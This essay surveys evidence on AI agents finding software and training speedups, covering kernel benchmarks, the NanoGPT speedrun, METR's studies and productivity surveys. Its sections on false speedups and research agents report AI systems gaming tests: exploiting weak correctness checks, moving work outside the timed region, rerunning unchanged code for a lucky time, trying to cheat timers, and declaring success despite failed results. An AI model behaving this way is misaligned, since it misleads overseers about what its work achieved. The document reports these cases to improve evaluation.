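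Ordinary software clearly has many easy gains. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* gives the example of adding an index to a database so the program no longer searches every row. The post claims that speedups of at least a thousandfold are common. But a company may have thousands of database queries that no expert has looked at, whereas a Transformer spends most of its time on a handful of operations that many experts have studied closely.

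Less studied parts of AI systems look more promising. Together AI reports cutting the time a customer's voice assistant took to produce its first 64 tokens from 281 milliseconds to 77. Its engineers did this by running an entire small model as a single kernel, on an older type of chip. The 3.6× speedup is close to the 3.7× that an H100 serving a single user could theoretically gain if launch delays disappeared. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the baseline was the customer's previous set-up, which may not have been well tuned.

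### Why faster algorithms on paper can be slower on a chip

Multiplying large tables of numbers takes up most of a model's arithmetic, and mathematicians have known faster methods for decades. The standard method can split each table into quarters and do eight smaller multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven, along with 18 additions. Using it once saves an eighth of the multiplication work.

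Multiplying two tables with 8,192 rows and columns, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes 1.1 milliseconds at best on a chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second and reads 3.5 terabytes per second. Strassen's method saves about 0.14 milliseconds of that arithmetic. But each of the method's 18 additions has to read two quarter-sized tables and write a third, which moves about 100 megabytes. Together the additions move 1.8 gigabytes and take 0.52 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as the method saves. On these assumptions, it breaks even at about 31,000 rows. Merging the additions with the multiplications could avoid some of the data movement, but the result would still have to beat kernels that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years.

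Other methods need even fewer operations in theory. Sherry and Thompson know of no working program for the best-known of these, published in 1990, because its advantage appears only for tables far larger than anyone uses. Such cases seem unusual, since in the 65% of algorithm families where they could count the actual steps, the real improvement was about as large as the theoretical one. But table multiplication is the exception that matters most for AI, and step counts leave out the time spent moving data.

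Something similar happened with attention. Before FlashAttention, researchers had proposed many approximate versions whose arithmetic grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Dao and colleagues say many of these gave no speedup in practice, because their inventors had concentrated on reducing FLOP and tended to ignore memory. They compared several on a set of tasks with texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens:

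| Method | Result | Speedup over standard attention | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | Exact | 1× | 59.3 |
| FlashAttention | Exact | 2.4× | 59.8 |
| Linformer | Approximate | 2.5× | 54.9 |
| Linear Attention | Approximate | 2.3× | 59.6 |
| Performer | Approximate | 1.8× | 58.9 |
| Reformer | Approximate | 1.3× | 57.6 |

Linformer was slightly faster than FlashAttention but scored worse, and the other three were slower. FlashAttention, an exact method that moves less data, did about as well as the methods that came out of years of work on reducing arithmetic. The approximate methods do better on longer texts, where the square of the length grows very large. Dao and colleagues also built a version of FlashAttention that skips most of the table and runs 2–4 times faster than the full version. Skipping arithmetic had disappointed on its own but became useful when combined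 with better handling of memory.

Researchers have also tried replacing a model's weight matrices with ones that have a regular structure and need fewer operations. Few people adopted these either, because the kernels for ordinary matrix multiplication are so well tuned. A new method can be slower in practice even if it would be faster with the same amount of tuning.

An idea can also become useful long after its publication, as in Josephson's example of multi-query attention. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, an Overcoming Bias blog post, suggests that reasonable ideas for algorithms may be plentiful but have to wait for hardware good enough to explore them. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes the related point that nobody reads a paper whose only evidence comes from tiny experiments.

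If they are right, the old literature contains some ideas that failed only because they were early, so it would be worth searching again whenever chips or models change. Few researchers would want to spend a career retrying other people's failures, but an AI assistant could retry them on every new chip.

### What happens when other people test published improvements

Even recent AI papers are an unreliable source of speedups. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer on the same tasks, in one shared codebase at Google. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either minor, such as a different activation function, or originally developed in that codebase.

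The original results may still be right, because a change can help in the program where its inventor tuned it and do nothing in another. The Google team mostly used the same settings for every change, and some changes might have done better with their own. But an engineer who adopts an idea from a paper has the same problem, and retuning a large model for each idea would be very expensive.

Various papers had claimed that new optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) later compared ten optimisers, including Muon and AdamW, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned each one carefully and tested it on models of four sizes with different amounts of training data.

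The best new optimisers, including Muon, were 1.4 times faster than AdamW for a model with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Much of the rest of their reported advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned versions of AdamW. For the smallest model, changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast.

Wen's team also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse near the end of training, so stopping a comparison early to save money is risky. Muon's result at 100 million parameters is consistent with the gain of about 1.5× that Jordan reported in the speedrun, which uses a model of nearly the same size. The drop to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters suggests that the speedrun overstates Muon's benefit for larger models. But 1.2 billion parameters is still small, and the developers of much bigger models have chosen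 to use Muon.

A real speedup of 1.1× can still be worth having, since it saves about $900,000 on a $10 million training run. But a company that expected the 2× speedup reported in a paper would have budgeted for savings of $5 million.

### Finding a link and choosing one

An AI assistant that searches the literature for speedups has to find techniques that might apply, choose which are worth trying, turn them into working code, and check whether the code runs faster.

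Finding candidates is the easiest part. Long before today's language models existed, Gordon and Lindsay (1996) reported recovering Swanson's connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease using word statistics computed from records in MEDLINE, a database of published medical research. Modern systems can also find papers that specialists have missed. In October 2025, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a website tracking them had listed as open. An OpenAI executive presented these as problems the model had solved. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution.

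Those searches began with a precise question, so the answer was easy to recognise. Connecting paging with the key-value cache is harder, because the two literatures use different words and neither mentions the other's problem. Testing today's models can't show whether a language model could have made that connection before 2023, because their training text includes material on PagedAttention.

Choosing among candidates is much harder. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's disease and ranked the results by how many connections they shared with it. Fish oil, the right answer, came 1,025th. Magnesium, the right answer for migraine, came 166th on that list. A second ranking method put both even lower. A doctor working down either list from the top would have given up long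 before reaching the right answer.

Suppose the right speedup is also 1,025th on its list. If each candidate got ten attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun, at 54 cents each, reaching the right one would cost about $5,500 in chip time. Writing the code would also take a programmer about four years, at one day per candidate. So for small experiments, the cost of a poor ranking is mainly programmers' time, and an assistant that could write the code cheaply would make a much worse list usable. For a technique that needs a test at 1% of the size of DeepSeek-V3's final run, the same search would cost about $86 million with one attempt per candidate, and only a good ranking would make it affordable.

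### Good ideas and ideas that look good

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals for language-model research by 49 researchers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own proposals on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which were the AI's. On average, they rated the AI's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8, but they judged the AI's ideas slightly less feasible.

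The AI also repeated itself. When Si's team asked it for 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, so asking for more soon stopped producing new ones, at least with that model and method.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a proposal written by either a human or an AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and other researchers then reviewed the finished work. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of these measures.

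Expert reviewers had evidently been impressed by proposals that didn't work very well. This is as much a problem with human judgement as with the AI's, and it suggests that reading a list of candidate speedups is a poor way to pick the good ones. However, the study is indirect evidence about literature searches, because the proposals were mostly new ways of prompting language models, not techniques from older fields, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old.

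### Writing the code and checking the result

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could implement improvements that people had already found. In each of its 19 tasks, an AI agent received the program that held one record in the NanoGPT speedrun and had to reproduce the speedup of the next record. Some agents also received a hint, which could be a description of the change, pseudocode (an outline of the program), or something like a short research paper.

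The agents used leading models from the first half of 2025. Even with hints, the best recovered less than half of the human speedup, and without hints, none recovered more than about a fifth. Detailed hints remove the need to find and choose an improvement, so the remaining shortfall comes from implementation and debugging. The drop without hints shows how much the agents also depended on being told what to try.

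Agents have improved since then. By March 2026 they had contributed to four records in the real contest, each of which had to be faster than anything people had done before. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can implement. The tools are also getting easier to use. Together AI says its ThunderKittens library lets programmers write kernels in 100 to 200 lines of code that used to take more than 1,000, which should help AI agents as well as people.

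*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take machine learning research from idea to paper with little human help, using six AI agents, one for each stage. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. A conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth.

Several of these failures would be serious in a search for speedups. When the planned method proved difficult, the agents switched to something simpler. They used familiar tools and settings from their training data even when the task called for others, and they declared success when the results plainly showed failure. An agent asked to try an obscure technique might therefore replace it with a common one without saying so, measure a small difference due to chance, and report that the obscure technique works. Four attempts are too few to show how often these failures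 happen.

Real speedups are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate techniques work, and that an agent's test passes 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The agent will report 8 real speedups and about 50 false ones. If it repeats the test with fresh, independent runs and keeps only the techniques that pass twice, about 6 real ones and 2 or 3 false ones remain. Repeating a test is easy when it takes a minute on eight chips, but it won't catch problems that affect both tests, such as an untuned baseline or a gain that disappears in larger models.

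*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had language models propose changes to a training program, ran the changes automatically, and used the results to guide the next proposals. Within ten rounds, it cut the time to train a small GPT-2-style model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Contestants in the public speedrun, which has a similar task, needed less than two minutes by March 2026, so the system was still rediscovering easy gains. The models often proposed sensible changes, but in most cases they stopped finding better ones after a few rounds.

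## What happens when AI agents can test each speedup themselves?

AI agents can look for speedups in existing code with the kind of propose-and-test loop that Si, Yang and colleagues used on a small training run. After each change, one test checks the new program's output against the old program's, and another times the new program. The fastest correct version becomes the starting point for the next round.

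Repeated testing works better for speed than for most research goals because an agent can measure the result of each attempt, often within seconds. Testing a new architecture for a large model takes far longer, and an agent can't use a timing test to choose which problem to work on next.

Quick tests also make up for unreliable proposals. If one proposal in 100 works, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one that does. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* cites an earlier experiment in which a model solved 15.9% of software problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250.

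### Kernels

KernelBench consists of 250 pieces of AI code written in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI. They range from single operations to complete older models such as AlexNet. For each piece, a language model must write a faster kernel. The kernel counts as correct if its output matches the original's to within about 0.01 on five sets of random inputs.

One task is to multiply a table of numbers by a diagonal table, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. At 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 137 billion FLOP, nearly all of them involving zeros. Several models wrote a kernel that multiplies each row by the matching number on the diagonal, which takes 17 million. This cuts the arithmetic about 8,000-fold, but the program ran only about 12 times faster, presumably because the chip still had to read and write the whole table. Even a 12-fold speedup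 was unusual, since most of the correct kernels in the first tests gave little or no speedup.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* repeated the exercise in February 2025 with more effort. By METR's count, the models in the original study had made the code 1.05 times faster on average. METR's agent ran eight attempts at a time, usually 300 per task, and built new attempts on the faster earlier ones. The speedup was 1.81× with OpenAI's o3-mini and 2.01× when METR took the best kernel from any model. METR attributes most of the improvement to the way it ran the models. It spent up to $35 per agent, versus around $1 in the original study, and results were still improving after 200 attempts.

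METR calculated that optimising a task with o3-mini pays for itself once the code runs for 27 hours on an H100. With a 1.81× speedup, a 27-hour job finishes in 15 hours, and the 12 hours saved are worth about $36 at $3 an hour. Human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, so nobody would have hired one to save $36.

However, the starting code was plain PyTorch that no expert had tuned, and METR didn't test people on the same tasks. Its agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints.

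### Code that experts had already tuned

Later systems have improved on expert work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) collects several examples. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover sped up a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Its version ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said the system used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but executed it better.

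AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, keeps a collection of candidate programs and uses Gemini models to alter the promising ones. It made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which Google said cut total training time by 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of the training run, and that is the most time that optimizing it could have saved.

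AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, 0.7% is worth $70 million a year.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project (March 2026) applied the loop to training methods. An agent changed a small training program, trained for five minutes on one H100, and kept the change if the loss fell. It tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20. Together, the kept changes cut the time nanochat takes to match GPT-2 by about 11%, or roughly half a per cent each. At $3 an hour, 700 five-minute runs cost about $175 in chip time, excluding the cost of running the agent.

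This is good evidence that easy gains remained in an expert's own project. Karpathy said he hadn't found them by hand. But most were small adjustments, such as new settings for AdamW, and some of the changes the agent kept only altered the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. A new seed can lower the loss in one run by luck without making the method better.

### A 52-fold speedup

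The largest published gains come from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026, also gives results for a kernel-writing task:

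| | Training code, average speedup | Hard kernel task, best speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental set-up |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52× | 399× |
| Time a skilled person needs | 4–8 hours for 4× | 1 hour for 4×, 8 hours for 200×, 40 hours for 300× |

A 52× speedup on this task doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. If a person can make code four times faster in a day, the code was far from well tuned. If it used 0.8% of the chip's peak speed, for example, a 52× speedup would bring it to about 42%, which is already within the normal range for large training runs. From there, better use of the chip could give at most another 2.4×.

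Every model also starts from the same slow code, so the scores of successive models shouldn't be multiplied together. Mythos Preview's program was about 1.5 times as fast as Opus 4.6's. That may still represent a lot of work, since on the kernel task a person needs 8 hours to reach 200× and another 32 hours to reach 300×. Anthropic doesn't say how long a person would need to reach 52×.

A small model with a fixed goal also leaves out much of the work in a real training run, such as keeping thousands of chips supplied with data and deciding which changes to try at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model of AI research, where AI may become very good at some kinds of optimisation while a lack of other algorithmic improvements still holds back progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing its researchers.

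### How a speedup can be false

A real speedup can mislead if the original program was slow. Anthropic used to give job applicants a program to speed up, and later made the test public. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, the original program takes 147,734 clock cycles, and Claude Opus 4.5 got it down to 1,363, a 108× speedup. A later version of the test starts with a program that takes 18,532 cycles, which would make the same result only a 13.6× speedup. The best human solution was even faster than Claude's, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed by how much. In another benchmark, AlgoTune, an agent achieved one of the largest speedups, 142×, by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard mathematics library.

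The correctness check can also be too weak. Some KernelBench tasks had outputs that always lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Since the check allows errors of 0.01, a program that only returns zero would pass. Other tasks gave nearly the same answer whatever the input, so a program could store the answer once and return it every time. METR removed 45 tasks for faults like these and repaired some others. It also threw out one impossibly fast kernel, which it believes had been given a piece of memory that still held the correct answer from the original program's run.

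Some programs appear fast only because of how they are timed. In Anthropic's training-code test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the result. METR discarded 17 kernels that split their work into separate streams on the chip, because its timer couldn't measure them reliably.

Faulty checks are more dangerous in this loop because it keeps whichever program appears fastest. If one proposal in a thousand wrongly passes a check, 300 attempts have a 26% chance of producing at least one false success. A program that skips the work will usually run faster than one that does it, so the loop will usually choose the program that skips it.

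Random variation has a similar effect. In one Anthropic example, Mythos Preview had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, 1.4% faster than the typical 7.58, although the code had not changed. If the measurements vary by about 0.7%, as these figures suggest, the best of 160 identical runs will on average look nearly 2% faster than a typical run, which is more than most genuine improvements to a well-tuned program achieve.

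Anthropic checks the record of every attempt for cheating, excludes those that fail the check, and has people review the highest scores. METR went further when it gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun. It put the timer and the loss calculation in files that the agents couldn't edit, and checked that the model was untrained when the clock started. It added these protections after agents tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task.

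### Apples that agents can reach

Cunningham and Shetty wanted to explain why agents can improve on the best human work and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, but an agent can reach only a share λ near the ground. Each dollar spent on people finds a fixed fraction *r_H* of the apples that remain, and each dollar spent on agents finds a fraction *r_A* of the low ones. After spending *x_H* on people and *x_A* on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

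$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Both kinds of spending reduce the number of low apples, but only spending on people reduces the number of high ones.

Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the apples and that, per $1,000, *r_H* is 0.1 and *r_A* is 1. Searching the lower branches then costs a tenth as much with agents as with people.

| Amount spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
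|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| $2,000 | 18.1% | 25.9% |
| $3,000 | 25.9% | 28.5% |
| $4,000 | 33.0% | 29.5% |
| $10,000 | 63.2% | 30.0% |

With these numbers, the cheapest plan is to spend the first $1,350 on agents and the rest on people. The agents pick 22% of the apples, which would have cost about $2,510 with people, so they save about $1,160. Spending another $1,350 on agents would pick only another 6% of the apples. The saving stays the same however long people keep searching, so it matters in a $5,000 project but is trivial if the project costs a million dollars.

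In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the low-hanging fruit is whatever improvements an agent can find. A large supply of agents would soon use these up, and extra people would still be just as useful for finding the rest. A better AI model can find harder improvements, so each new release should bring another burst of easy gains followed by another stall. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate from the evidence that agents in March 2026 could match between a week and a month of professional work on a given problem.

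The model leaves out several ways agents could be worth more. People may search faster with an agent's help, and a human discovery may make new improvements possible for agents to find. The model also assumes that search requires only thinking, but some ideas need expensive experiments.

### What $10,000 buys

In this example, people overtake the agents when spending reaches a little over $3,400. METR (2026) calls this amount the agent's expenditure horizon. In July 2026, it published estimates for several real agents working on the speedrun.

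To find out what human progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on changes that made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from its code, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500 at $150 an hour.

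Agents based on six AI models then started from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could use 32 H100s and spend up to about $10,000 over five days. They usually spent 70% to 90% of the money on experiments. A person spending $10,000 would be expected to gain about 4%.

METR repeated the timing of every claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300.

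Even the real gains varied in quality. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was very close to the target. The speedrun's maintainer would reject this trick because it is tuned so precisely to this contest. He would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. His favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training text, which the agent found by studying how long each step took. But most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants were different combinations of a few settings.

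The starting point matters too. In earlier tests that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and it named later records from memory. METR therefore moved the start to record 78 and found that none of the models could name any record after it. But people had already used agents to reach record 78, which probably left fewer easy gains for the agents METR tested.

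The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its human figure is probably too low. It leaves out around 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the two contributors reported spending on an average record. The figure also leaves out spending on chips, but this was only $3,000–4,000 for each contributor over all their records.

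The comparison suggests that progress in the speedrun depends more on good ideas than on the number of chips or attempts. People mostly worked with a single chip, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents had 32 chips and could try hundreds of variants, yet they found less improvement per dollar.

More people with such ideas probably would have helped. METR estimates that the whole contest took about 1,650 hours of human work up to April 2026, less than one person's full-time work for a year, and made training 33 times faster. Before 2025, when contributors mostly borrowed published techniques, a 1% gain cost about $200. Since then the cost has stayed near $2,500, even as training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half.

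In the Jones model, a steady cost means that β is close to zero in this period, well below the 1.5 that comes from assuming constant effort over the whole contest. METR doubts that the cost would stay so steady over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out people who tried but never set a record.

### Was labour the missing input?

In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (2026), Dan Luu argues that most software was slow because tuning it took too much skilled labour. When he worked on chips and search engines, he often had to decide whether a change that might save 2% was worth days of verification. He estimates that agents have made such work perhaps a thousand times cheaper.

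Suppose an engineer takes ten days to make a change that cuts a program's running cost by 2%. At $150 an hour, the work costs $12,000, so it pays for itself within a year only if the program costs at least $600,000 a year to run. If an agent can do the same work for $12, that threshold falls to $600 a year. A huge number of programs cost between $600 and $600,000 a year to run, and until recently nobody had a good reason to tune them.

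Luu's own results are more modest than that suggests. He spent a few minutes having an agent add a compiler to ripgrep, a program that searches files for text. A few simple searches became two to four times faster, but the gain was about 7% on a representative set of his real searches where the compiler should help.

In a longer project, an agent worked for a month on a program that matches patterns in text. The program did well on the public benchmark the agent had practiced on, but was more than ten times slower than the best programs on tests the agent hadn't seen. After Luu warned the agent about hidden tests, its program improved to roughly the level of the second-best group. Luu concludes that current models are poor at designing experiments, so a person has to set up a good test before the loop can run safely. He wrote the essay quickly and warns that its data may contain errors.

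Cheap labour should therefore matter most for AI code that few experts have looked at, such as a small research group's kernels. The largest companies could already afford to optimise their code. METR's 2025 kernel study estimates that a leading laboratory spends around five engineer-years making each model architecture run efficiently, which costs about $1.5 million at $300,000 per engineer-year. A company that spends billions on chips would recover that by saving even 0.1% of its chip spending.

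AlphaEvolve found a gain at Google large enough to pay for hundreds of engineers, so the cost of labour can't explain why nobody had noticed it. In the speedrun, an agent called Station discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that METR says people had missed for months. Nobody has disclosed how much compute Station used or how many of its other ideas failed.

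## Has AI assistance quickened progress overall?

Agents can now speed up code that experts had already tuned, but tuning code is only part of AI research. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 60 hours' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes 6 hours and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 hours and finishes about 2.2 times faster. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, so the speedup could not exceed 2.5×.

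When AI makes a task faster, people do more of it, so measuring speed on the tasks they now choose can greatly overstate the gain in useful output. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. If this takes one hour instead of 20, the researcher has done the task 20 times faster, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the project is barely further along.

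### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within AI systems. They consider a system with two parts whose costs add, so that its overall efficiency *A* depends on the efficiency of each part:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

For example, when a developer trains a model to reason, the model writes practice answers and the developer then adjusts its parameters. Suppose each step accounts for half the cost, and AI doubles the efficiency of writing answers every three months but can't improve the adjustment step.

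| Month | Cost of writing answers | Cost of adjusting parameters | Overall efficiency | Gain over three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | – |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 6 | 12.5 | 50 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 9 | 6.3 | 50 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 12 | 3.1 | 50 | 1.88 | 6% |

Efficiency rises by 88% in the first year and 6% in the second, even though AI keeps improving the step it works on just as quickly. Someone extrapolating from the first three months might have expected efficiency to triple within a year. Progress picks up again only if AI starts to improve the other step.

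Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI will probably help most with the parts of model training where results are easy to check. A burst of faster kernels would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

### Trials and surveys

METR ran a randomised trial of AI assistance between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software projects, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI for each task. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, which quotes the trial's abstract, says the developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects. Most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

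Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. They knew their code unusually well, which probably left less for an assistant to add, and the AI tools were much weaker than today's.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

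METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

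Because trials were becoming impractical, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much AI had increased the value and the speed of their work. The median answers were 1.4–2× for value, depending on the wording of the question, and 3× for speed. On one version of the value question, the median respondent estimated 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027.

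The survey's estimate for March 2025 falls within the period of the first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. Both results could be right, since the survey covered different people doing different work, but the trial showed that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

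METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### The fourfold claim at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff reported a larger productivity gain, about 4×, in the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to METR, this figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. The surveys for two earlier Claude models had fewer than 20 respondents each.

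Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that "4×" could mean different things. It could mean that AI helps the company as much as if every employee did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. It could also mean that the tasks people did last week would have taken four times as long without AI, though many of those tasks may have been low-value ones, such as making dashboards. Having four times as many employees would be different again, because a larger staff is less useful than the same staff working faster. Anthropic hasn't said which of these it asked about.

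Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that the gain is 4× in the first sense. Its low-confidence guess is 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone. It also estimates how much faster AI would progress if the 4× were real:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

The exponent of 0.55 accounts for experiments needing chips as well as people. The fractions assume that better algorithms produce two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which faster staff would not affect, produce the rest. With Redwood's own guess of 1.55×, the same formula implies that overall progress is only about 18% faster.

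Redwood considers any value from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent. Over that range, a true 4× gain would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

### Counting code

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this says about research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI doesn't help with the other half at all, Kwa (2026) estimates the gain in research output as

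$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

This formula assumes that code and other research work can replace each other to a moderate extent. Kwa found that changing this assumption has little effect on the gain in research output. If they are poor substitutes, researchers would use the time AI saves to do other work and spend only 17% of their time coding. AI would then have to make them 23 times faster at coding to produce eight times as much code, and the gain in research output would be 2.75×. If they are good substitutes, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, AI would need to make them only 4.8 times faster to produce the same amount of code, and the gain would be 2.9×.

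Kwa's estimate depends more on whether the code is equally valuable. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they used AI. If Anthropic's code is now about 1.8 times as long for the same work, output has risen only 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate drops to roughly 2×. Researchers may also be using AI to write a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand. After weighing these problems, Kwa settles on about 2.5×, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

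Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. This is still consistent with a large gain for individual researchers. Using the same exponent of 0.55, Kwa calculates that a 2.8× gain in researchers' output would make research and development about 1.8 times faster.

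Anthropic and Redwood differ on how large a productivity gain from AI would be needed to double the pace of progress. Redwood reports that Anthropic expects the required gain to be about ten times larger than the one it observes, or around 40× if the observed gain is 4×. Redwood's formula gives about 5×. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether the two disagree about how research works or measure productivity differently.

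### What laboratories have measured since

In September 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic published a more detailed measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As Tadepalli describes it, they divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated each one. The share of this work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

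If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the work would go 1.35 times faster. Claude's help with tasks it doesn't lead would raise that figure, and time spent supervising it would lower it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check individual ratings.

Some evidence also suggests that AI is getting better at research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But they also note that recent models have low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

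OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it now had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, under human direction. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat. The laboratories have published much more evidence that AI is automating more of their work than that it is helping them find more improvements.

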